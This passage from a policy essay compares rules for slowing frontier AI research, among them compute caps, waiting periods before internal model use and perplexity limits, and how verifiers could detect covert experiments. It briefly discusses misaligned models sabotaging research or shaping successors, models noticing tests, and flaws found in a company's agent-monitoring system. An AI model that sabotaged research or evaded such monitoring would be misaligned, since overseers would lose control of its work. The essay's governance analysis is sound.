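The same allowance of 2.1 million chip-days would cover more than 700,000 runs of 10^20 FLOP, the size of a typical small ablation. Ten thousand such runs would use 0.2 per cent of the company's compute.

Most past discoveries would fit easily within the cap. The experiments behind all 36 innovations that Barnett studied would together use less than 5 per cent of one two-week compute allowance. Even with twenty failures for every success, a company could repeat all of that research in about two weeks under the cap.

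A cap therefore does little to stop a company from finding ideas in small models. It makes the later stages harder, because confirming an idea at larger sizes, generating data and training the final model use most of the compute.

A sensible company under a compute cap would also drop its least productive work first. Epoch AI points out that different uses of compute improve a model by very different amounts, and that reasoning training often yields more per FLOP than other kinds of post-training. The company could also have people write more reinforcement learning tasks by hand.

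### Waiting periods

Amodei's outline for American legislation includes a waiting period that restricts which AI models may help with research. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

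Anthropic is trying a shorter restriction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models.

A waiting period does not limit small experiments. Researchers can run as many ablations and sweeps as they like during the 14 days, as long as their agents use an older model. The rule slows preparation only by as much as the new model would have sped it up.

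Lifland reports how far two kinds of waiting period would postpone a Superhuman AI Researcher and an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. These are median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI for nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

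In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training gains only two or three days, because it happens once. A waiting period applies to each new AI model, so the company's agents are always some weeks behind its best system. The effect compounds, because slower research delays the next AI model, which then has its own waiting period.

The estimates are generous in one respect, because Lifland assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could improve its models in many small steps without triggering the rule.

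annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to prevent this. A new model would be covered once any saved version of it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small steps would add up. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The number would start at 10 and might rise to 90. The company could keep training the model in the meantime, since a rule that also stopped training would encourage it to save fewer versions for testers to examine.

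Other proposals are stricter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would let them use only models that they have released to the public, so that outsiders could see what was speeding up the research. By his calculation, Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026. He accepts that this rule would not slow AI enough by itself.

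Critics who want a halt find Anthropic's trial almost worthless. Häggström (2026) had compared Amodei's earlier plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude may separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during the waits.

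### Serving only customers

The AI Futures Project also describes a rule under which a company may use its chips only to run existing models for outside customers and must leave the rest idle. This would stop every experiment at the company, from a frontier run to a ten-minute ablation, without anyone having to define research or judge its purpose. Universities and small developers could continue their experiments if the rule covered only frontier companies.

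The project thinks the US government could impose this almost immediately, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. A company would keep its revenue, and might even increase it, because more chips would be available for customers.

The company could still do some preparation. It could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and its staff could still read papers, design architectures and find more efficient ways to run models. The company could also ask a customer to generate and filter data with its models, then buy the data back. The project would therefore require companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data.

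The rule would also stop safety research that needs the company's chips, and exempting that research would bring back the problem of telling safety work from capabilities work. The project's next step would require at least 70 per cent of compute to go to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities R&D.

Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with all its competitors, so auditors could mostly check whether it had published the work rather than decide what kind of work it was. However, a company might keep its best private methods out of its safety experiments, which could make those experiments less relevant to its real models. The project would start with a minimum of about 5 per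 cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it if the arrangement worked.

Even a complete stop in one country would gain only limited time. The project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies halted.

### A limit on perplexity

Pachocki's proposed limit on pre-training loss would stay in place until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He states the limit as a perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's loss. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.2, meaning the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

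Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a perplexity limit does not loosen as methods improve, because it applies to the model's performance. In the invented example of designs P and Q, Q reaches a loss of 1.82 with 10^26 FLOP, and P needs about a twelfth as much compute. If the limit were set at that loss, a developer would have to stop there with either design.

The perplexity limit would not stop developers from preparing for larger runs. Small models have high perplexity, so no ablation, sweep or scaling-law run would come near the limit. A developer could find design P, predict its loss at full size and choose all the settings for a run it was not yet allowed to complete. Larsen and colleagues would be much more in favour of the proposal if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

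They also worry that post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pre-trained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. In that case, the limit would not prevent the most important step. Pachocki lists advances outside pre-training among the weaknesses of his idea.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give any text containing a Z zero probability. An auditor would notice that at once, but might miss a change in how the model divides text into tokens or a dataset that makes its predictions slightly worse.

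### Comparing the rules

The estimates in this table assume that developers obey, and the entries for cost and safety research are rough judgments.

| Rule | Delay | Main cost to the developer | Room for safety research | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent cap | About a year | Most of its research compute | Ample, if it has little effect on capabilities | How the company uses all its chips |
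| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | Research with older models | Ample, including work on the new model | Which models help with capabilities R&D |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 2 to 4 weeks | Small | The same | The same |
| Customers only | Nearly as long as the rule lasts | All research on its own chips | Almost none | That every chip in use serves an outside customer |
| Perplexity limit | Depends on how long it lasts and how far post-training can go | Its next generation of pre-trained models | Ample | Each model's score on a shared test, and signs of gaming |

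The customers-only rule is the simplest to check but restricts safety research the most. A perplexity limit requires the least information about a company's daily work, but it also does the least to limit preparation. A waiting period concerns only a few models, but an auditor has to examine what those models are doing and decide whether it counts as capabilities R&D. Lifland points out that a company could break almost any of these rules by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so he thinks even waiting periods need verified reports of how companies use their compute.

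### Blocking new models or limiting compute

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using risky new models internally than make them move compute away from research. He discusses this mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments. Amodei similarly leans toward blocking the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have advanced further than their safety and security.

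In its discussion of waiting periods, the AI Futures Project makes a good argument for temporarily banning internal use of a model rather than capping compute. A misaligned model that helps with AI research could sabotage the work or train its successor to share its aims. Under a compute cap, the company could still use that model within its allowance, while a ban on internal use would keep the model away from its successor for as long as the ban lasted. The ban also has a larger effect if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, which is when a delay is most valuable. People who doubt this will happen may accept the ban because they expect it to have little effect on them.

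Lifland and Dean (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research at once, whereas a waiting period does little until AI contributes a large share of the work. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the longer-term benefits of keeping new models out of research. They think the two rules are close enough that people should push for whichever is more feasible.

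The choice between a cap and a waiting period also depends on whether labour can replace compute, which is unsettled. If experiments are the bottleneck, better agents add little, so a cap is much stronger. If agents can make up for missing experiments, a waiting period takes away more of what drives progress. A regulator who doesn't know which is true would be safer combining the two rules. For small-scale research, the cap has a clear advantage because it at least makes a developer choose between experiments, while a waiting period lets the developer do all of them.

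### Who should give up compute for safety research

Larsen and Dean would take compute from capabilities R&D and give much of it to customers. Gan's finding that safety research can take its extra compute from customers, with little gained by also cutting capability research, rests on these assumptions:

- At full speed, one company gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.
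- Its total compute doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it gets.
- Half of the normal progress in safety needs no compute of its own.
- Customers may lose services worth about two months of normal use, and no capability may arrive more than a year late.
- The danger ends once AI surpasses top experts, and customers can then use all the compute that capability research no longer needs.

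Gan takes his starting risk of 75 per cent, which falls to 51 per cent in his main case, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as a forecast. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, taking compute from customers lowers it to 14 per cent.

In this model, customers lose services if safety research takes their compute. They also lose out if it takes compute from capability research, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free at the end. In the main case, shifting a little more compute from customers to safety research reduces risk by about a third more per unit of lost service than shifting it from capability research.

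That result depends heavily on the last assumption in the list. If customers could not use the freed compute, finishing early would be worth less to them, and capability research should lose some of its share too. Allowing larger losses of service also favours cuts to research, because each further cut to service hurts customers more than the last.

The best source of compute for safety also depends on how a company already divides its compute. Gan calculates that capability research becomes the better source once it takes more than 64 per cent of the total. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company starts at 64 per cent. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 per cent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes safety research and other internal uses. For companies that already spend this much on research, Gan's model supports taking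 the compute for safety from capability research.

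## What a verifier could observe inside a declared developer

A declared developer is an organisation that the verifier knows about and that has accepted monitoring. The verifier only has to work out what research the developer is doing, not search for it. How well it can do this depends on how much the developer lets it see.

Suppose a frontier company runs the earlier two-model ablation of new layer connections. Its interpretability team also trains two models of the same size on the old design, from different random starting values, to compare their internal structures. Each of the four models takes 10^20 FLOP, or about nine hours on eight H100s. The layer experiment is preparation for a frontier run, but the interpretability experiment probably is not.

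Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous systems and methods from spreading. He ranks the mechanisms in each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. He had in mind the MIRI draft, under which a company such as OpenAI would stop frontier capabilities research but could keep serving its existing models. Under a pause that permits some research, inspectors would have the harder job of sorting allowed experiments from forbidden ones.

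### Power and chip telemetry

Telemetry consists of measurements from running chips and the equipment around them, such as power draw and memory traffic. It exposes less than any other evidence from inside a developer, but a verifier can often use it to tell training from inference. A training run repeats the same step thousands of times, so its power use is high and regular, and the chips exchange corrections after each step. Inference for customers rises and falls with demand and spends more time fetching parameters from memory. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because it alternates between training and inference.

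A meter on the whole building would miss both experiments, because eight H100s draw at most 5.6 kilowatts while a million draw 700 megawatts. A meter on each chip would show two nine-hour training jobs for each experiment, with almost identical traces, because the models are the same size and read the same amount of text. That would be enough to enforce a ban on all new training, but it would not show what either experiment was for. Scher suggests automated classifiers for this kind of data, but expects that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be difficult to enforce with them.

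The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes meters that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The meters would record each chip's energy use and communication with other chips, and would reveal any tampering, but they could not verify anything about the computation itself. Chips with built-in verification might one day be able to do so. Experts consulted on this idea gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

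Telemetry is more useful for checking what a developer has already declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies how to check declared workloads against the electric current a chip draws. The check needs a reference for comparison, and the paper also examines what happens when that reference is incomplete or corrupt. Such a check might catch a company that declared inference and ran training, but it would be much less likely to catch one that described the layer experiment as interpretability work.

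Developers reveal few technical secrets this way, but they do reveal some. The UN board warns that even basic facts such as a data centre's location and capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. A long record of power use could also show a rival when a frontier training run began.

None of this is ready for use in a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. Scher also lists chip monitoring among the mechanisms that still need significant research.

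### Job schedules and chip-hours

Companies with many researchers and a limited number of chips use a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs where and when. Its records typically include each job's owner, start time, length and number of chips.

A verifier can use these records to calculate the most compute a run could have used. Eight H100s working at peak speed for nine hours could perform about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so neither experiment could have exceeded a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, whatever its purpose. A verifier that only had to enforce a compute threshold could rely mostly on schedules, provided it counted a job and its continuations as a single run.

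Schedules also show series of related jobs, but here each experiment is only a pair of equal runs. The schedule entries differ only in team name, which helps a verifier only if teams keep to their own subjects.

A rival would learn more from a developer's computing schedule than from a record of its power use. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how the research institute uses time budgets and fair-share allocation to prioritize high-impact research while keeping its chips busy. Anyone who could read a frontier company's time budgets would know which projects its managers thought most important, and could probably guess when the next large run was due.

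### Workload logs and compute allocation disclosures

A workload log adds what each job ran. Larsen and Dean would build a compute allocation disclosure on such a log, in four steps.

The first step is logging. Each job goes into the company's database as one of four types: R&D, inference for outside customers, inference inside the company, or monitoring. For an R&D job, the entry includes the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. It also includes links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents that the job started in turn. The entry for one of the two models in the layer experiment might look like this:

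| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workload type | R&D |
| Owner | A researcher on the architecture team |
| Chip type | H100 |
| Time window | 12 January, 21:00, to 13 January, 06:00 |
| Chip-hours | 72 |
| Code | Training script with the new layer connections |
| Datasets | General web text, 17 billion tokens |
| Started by | A research agent |
| Jobs and agents started | None |

The entry has no field for the job's purpose, so an auditor would have to infer it from the code or follow the link to the agent and read its instructions. Larsen and Dean would keep transcripts of inference inside the company, except where an agreement not to retain data prevents this.

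In the second step, the company totals its chip-hours, estimates how much of its hardware was idle, and classifies each job as capabilities work or something else. It uses a written definition, such as Larsen and Dean's own or the narrower one by Westover and Sheffield. AI systems and people would share the work. At a company with a million H100s, the job above would use about one five-millionth of two weeks' compute. People could check samples of jobs this small but could hardly read them all, so an AI classifier would probably label most ablations.

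In the third step, the company would publish a report that gives the totals, explains its method, lists possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimates the error rate. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it somewhere that false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety framework that frontier developers have to publish under SB 53, a California law, and move as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the company's chief executive and board would want to be sure the figures were true.

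In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland says the auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see is allocated as claimed and that no hidden compute is in use. He considers the audit essential but public release only desirable. A confidential version would protect more secrets, but competitors would then have to trust the auditor's word that a company was slowing down.

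Larsen and Dean think these basic steps are not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to misreport. With additional measures, they estimate that error could stay at about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a system that companies have yet to build. Its importance for small experiments depends partly on what the 6 per cent is a share of. For a company with a million H100s and a 15 per cent cap on capabilities R&D, the possibilities over two weeks are:

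| Base of the 6 per cent | Chip-days in doubt | Equivalent runs of 10^22 FLOP | Equivalent runs of 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 840,000 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| Its allowance for capabilities R&D | 126,000 | 440 | 44,000 |

On the first reading, a company could report 15 per cent while using 21, which would weaken a cap but not defeat it. But the experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's survey would fit inside even the smaller margin. An audit this accurate could show that a company had made a large cut in its research, but not that it had stopped looking for new methods.

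Some problems would also be hard for any auditor to find. Larsen and Dean mention deception by executives, conspiracies unknown to the leadership, and a gradual drift towards favourable classifications that can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

### Code and training data

A verifier could tell the two experiments apart fairly easily by reading the scripts. One script contains a new way of connecting layers, while the other contains the old design, two random seeds and tools for looking inside the finished models.

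Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first among his twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. An AI system would screen all of a developer's research and production code for restricted work, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security holes.

Code is also among a developer's most valuable assets. Someone who read the layer experiment's script could describe the new design to a rival in a few minutes. Scher's reviewer would therefore report only findings that matter for compliance, such as that a script implements a new training algorithm, and would not show the script to human inspectors. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, could help keep the script private. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that both sides agree on a program that each can inspect, then run it on private inputs and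 learn only the result. The board doubts that this protection would withstand every state's attacks.

Inspectors would still have to know that the right review took place every time, and that the reviewing AI was competent, resistant to manipulation and not trying to sabotage the inspection. They would also have to deal with its mistakes. If a company ran 3,500 small experiments a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, people would have to investigate 35 false alarms a day. At 10 per cent they would have to investigate 350, and the company might reasonably complain that the inspection was stopping its permitted research.

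Datasets reveal more about experiments with data mixtures than about architecture ablations, which usually train on ordinary text. If a rule limited the use of AI-generated text, inspectors could test the training data for it, but they would first have to confirm that the developer had trained the model on the data it handed over. Researchers proposed methods for this in 2023, but Scher thinks they need more work before anyone relies on them. A company's data mixture is also a trade secret.

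Even a verifier who sees all of a developer's code and data can't always tell what an experiment is for, since the same script may run a learning-rate sweep for a model meant for phones or for a frontier model.

### Research plans, records and signed statements

A team's research plans are the best evidence of what it means to do with its results. Under pre-registration, a developer would submit these plans to the verifier before starting, and an automated system could screen most of them quickly. Hospitals and universities already review plans for research on people similarly, though much more slowly.

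Scher expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also take away an excuse, because if forbidden research went ahead, either the verifier had misclassified the plan or the developer had bypassed registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. A verifier could learn the purpose of the layer experiment from its plan, but even an honest plan for interpretability work could not rule out an unexpected benefit to the next frontier model.

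Registering every ablation would be impractical at a company whose agents start thousands of them. A developer could instead register a line of work, with the number and sizes of runs it expects to need, and an inspector could compare these figures with the workload log.

Scher's other mechanisms for checking documents apply after the work is done. In one, the developer keeps records of meetings, code changes and chip use, and gives inspectors the ones they request. It could also enter its code in a cryptographically signed ledger, which would make later changes to the record detectable. He considers this easier to introduce than resident auditors and more acceptable to companies, but weaker as evidence. Another mechanism would require developers to submit their results for review before publishing them, but it would not cover results they intend to keep private.

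Plans and meeting notes expose more than code does, because they cover ideas the company has not tried yet. They may name the next model and give its size and expected date.

The cheapest mechanism is a signed statement in which several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, regularly attest that the company has no restricted research under way or planned. American law already makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. An employee could also sign a false statement in good faith, since even the head of a division may not know what every agent in it has run.

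### Staff and their AI agents

An auditor who works in the building can ask why a team ran an experiment and notice when the answer doesn't match the team's priorities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher uses this as the model for resident auditors at AI companies. The comparison slightly overstates what AI auditors could do, because a reactor's safe operation is far better defined than preparatory research.

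Interviews can reveal intentions that nobody wrote down. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Employees may also report violations on their own initiative, although this matters most for projects that a verifier doesn't know about.

More intrusive mechanisms monitor employees directly. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on work devices, and automated analysis could mean that no person reads most employees' files. Many companies already run such software, but without outside oversight. Scher's lowest-ranked mechanism for declared organisations would move high-risk researchers into secured offices without personal devices. He warns that governments could misuse badly designed mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. Moving researchers into secured offices would also be a severe measure if the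 aim were only to detect an ablation run overnight.

AI agents are easier to monitor than people because they do much of their work in text, all of which a company can keep. Classifiers could read the agents' instructions, tool use and output for signs of restricted research, much as AI companies already screen customers' conversations for misuse. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people that way. As agents take over more research, a verifier could therefore learn more about how a developer's experiments came about without reading employees' email.

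He expects it would be fairly simple to add AI research to the list of prohibited uses, but much harder to prove to an outsider that the monitoring covered everything. Experience so far supports some caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's own agents up to 21 July. It adds that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but that METR has not verified the fixes.

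A verifier could also restrict chips to running models from an approved list, chosen because they can't do forbidden research. But testers can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and the closest precedent for this kind of restriction, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

### Unexplained gains in capability

A verifier with little access to a developer's research could test its models instead. If a pause limits training compute but the developer's models keep getting better, someone is probably improving the methods or the data. Scher treats such a gain as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Researchers are poor at predicting how much capability a given amount of compute should produce, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

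Measurement is imprecise even with unusually good access. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Its main estimate from benchmark scores, as Bot Mutiny reports, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A 20 per cent gain in training efficiency from a series of ablations would be hard to detect in figures this uncertain.

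The test would also detect progress late. If the company saves its results for the end of the pause, its existing models will show no gain. Capability tests can therefore help enforce a long halt, but they reveal almost nothing about preparation during a six-week pause. Outsiders could test public models without exposing many secrets, but the company would have to give them access to unreleased ones.

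### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators now work inside both companies. The fullest look at research activity so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's R&D. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

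METR's access to Anthropic covered several kinds of evidence a verifier would want, including training metrics and conversations with researchers who could explain them. METR also saw estimates of the company's algorithmic progress, which are close to what a verifier would need to calculate how fast research continues during a pause. It could not publish those estimates, and Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore has METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning.

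METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which is the central figure in a compute allocation disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and says this is why the company gives evaluators deep access instead. A compute audit would fit that reasoning well, so the dropped check is a discouraging sign for anyone who hopes companies will volunteer for one.

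Outside reviewers with this kind of access can still disagree with their host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access so that it can assess risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. They may well see experiments that prepare for the next model, but Anthropic has set no limit on such experiments for them to check.

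OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, with access limited to an agreed scope. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors, during training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour after training.

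Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks it falls short, though he is glad that credible groups are doing useful work there and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. For verifying a pause, what assessors study matters more than how much access they have. An assessor who studies whether a model deceives its testers needs that model and its training records. To judge whether OpenAI was preparing its next frontier run, the same person would need the schedules, code and plans of teams whose experiments may have nothing to do with deception.

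## Experiments on undeclared computers

Evaluators inside a company can examine only the computers they know about. Someone could run the ablation of new layer connections, which takes eight H100s about nine hours per model, on a server that no verifier knows exists. The server might belong to a startup, a university, a foreign government or the company itself. A frontier training run is much harder to hide because it needs so much more equipment:

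| | 8 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 13 kilowatts | 1.6 megawatts | 160 megawatts |
| American homes using the same power | 11 | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Price in mid-2025 | $250,000 | $31 million | $3.1 billion |
| Floor space for the chips | Part of one rack | 200 square metres | 20,000 square metres |
| Time for 10^22 FLOP | 36 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
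| Time for 10^26 FLOP | 980 years | 8 years | 29 days |

The power figures use the allowance in Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) of about 1 kilowatt per chip for a working server and another 0.6 kilowatts for cooling. Floor space for the two larger clusters is scaled proportionally from Parshall's estimate for 20,000 chips. Prices are scaled proportionally from the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s, and the times assume the rate Meta achieved.

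### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips that inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the forbidden amount of compute shrinks. They call the amount at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for hidden chips.

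A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment, so analysts can look for it in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

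Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure depends on this single test, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also depends on nobody hiding the site. If someone is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales records help, but not enough to find every server. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the total. If only one chip in a thousand escaped notice, the missing chips would be enough for 2,500 eight-chip servers. Because AI chips typically last only a few years, tracking new ones would gradually reduce this problem over a halt lasting decades, but it would be almost no help in a six-week pause.

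About eight H100s were enough for many of the innovations in Barnett's survey. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world, though he did not study the question in detail.

Parshall's results, published five months later, are more encouraging. A sixteen-chip cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as twenty homes. That would be obvious on a household's electricity meter and would look odd on a business's own meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and BC Hydro in Canada cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent; cannabis growers had been responsible for much of it.

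A cluster is harder to notice when it shares an electricity meter with a much larger user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide a cluster of sixteen chips, so inspectors would have to visit sites to find these clusters. This is manageable if the aim is to catch a large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such clusters for two years. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one if they made fewer than 3,000 random visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes.

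But a small experiment needs only one cluster. By the same reasoning, inspectors would have to make about 112,000 visits a year for two years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. They would also need to trust the meter readings, and a government has less reason to trust a rival's utilities than its own.

Inspectors who found an undeclared cluster might not have found a violation, because the MIRI draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. They would still have to establish what the owner had run on the chips.

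### Whistleblowers, interviews and searches

People can reveal a project that leaves no visible trace. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among his mechanisms for finding covert research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including whistleblowers, spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible and available within a year.

Rewards may encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a share of the penalty might be worth little if the offender is a small laboratory with no money. A fraud programme that the US Justice Department (2026) announced in October may be a better model, because it pays an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. Scher and colleagues would offer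 whistleblowers and their families asylum. They are more cautious about cash rewards, which a government might see as paying its citizens to betray it.

American AI employees still have little legal protection. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly complained in 2024, among other things, that whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A legal ban on certain research, unlike a company's voluntary pause, would partly close this gap, since an employee who reported a forbidden experiment would be reporting lawbreaking.

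Whistleblowing also works much better against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 98 per cent if 200 people know, 64 per cent if 50 know, and 6 per cent if 3 know.

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, without waiting for someone to come forward, and the agency could track where they work. If a former frontier researcher says that her startup makes accounting software, an interviewer can check that claim against the people it hires and the computing power it rents. Scher would also fund research into lie detection, but only as an additional source of leads, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

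Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments and recruit informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds another source of evidence, the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Those records are more likely to expose a large site than one server. Scher thinks secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. But some offenders might reveal themselves by publishing their results.

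A search can then provide proof. Researchers need notes, code and experiment logs for their work, so a seized computer may show exactly what they tested. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. The MIRI draft instead provides for challenge inspections, which require the host country to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty a year, so inspectors would need a good tip before using one. The agreement's Executive Council must also approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China, so either government could apparently block a search of its own territory.

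### The number of people with the skills

All these methods are easier if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues give several estimates, from the narrowest group to the broadest:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
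| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

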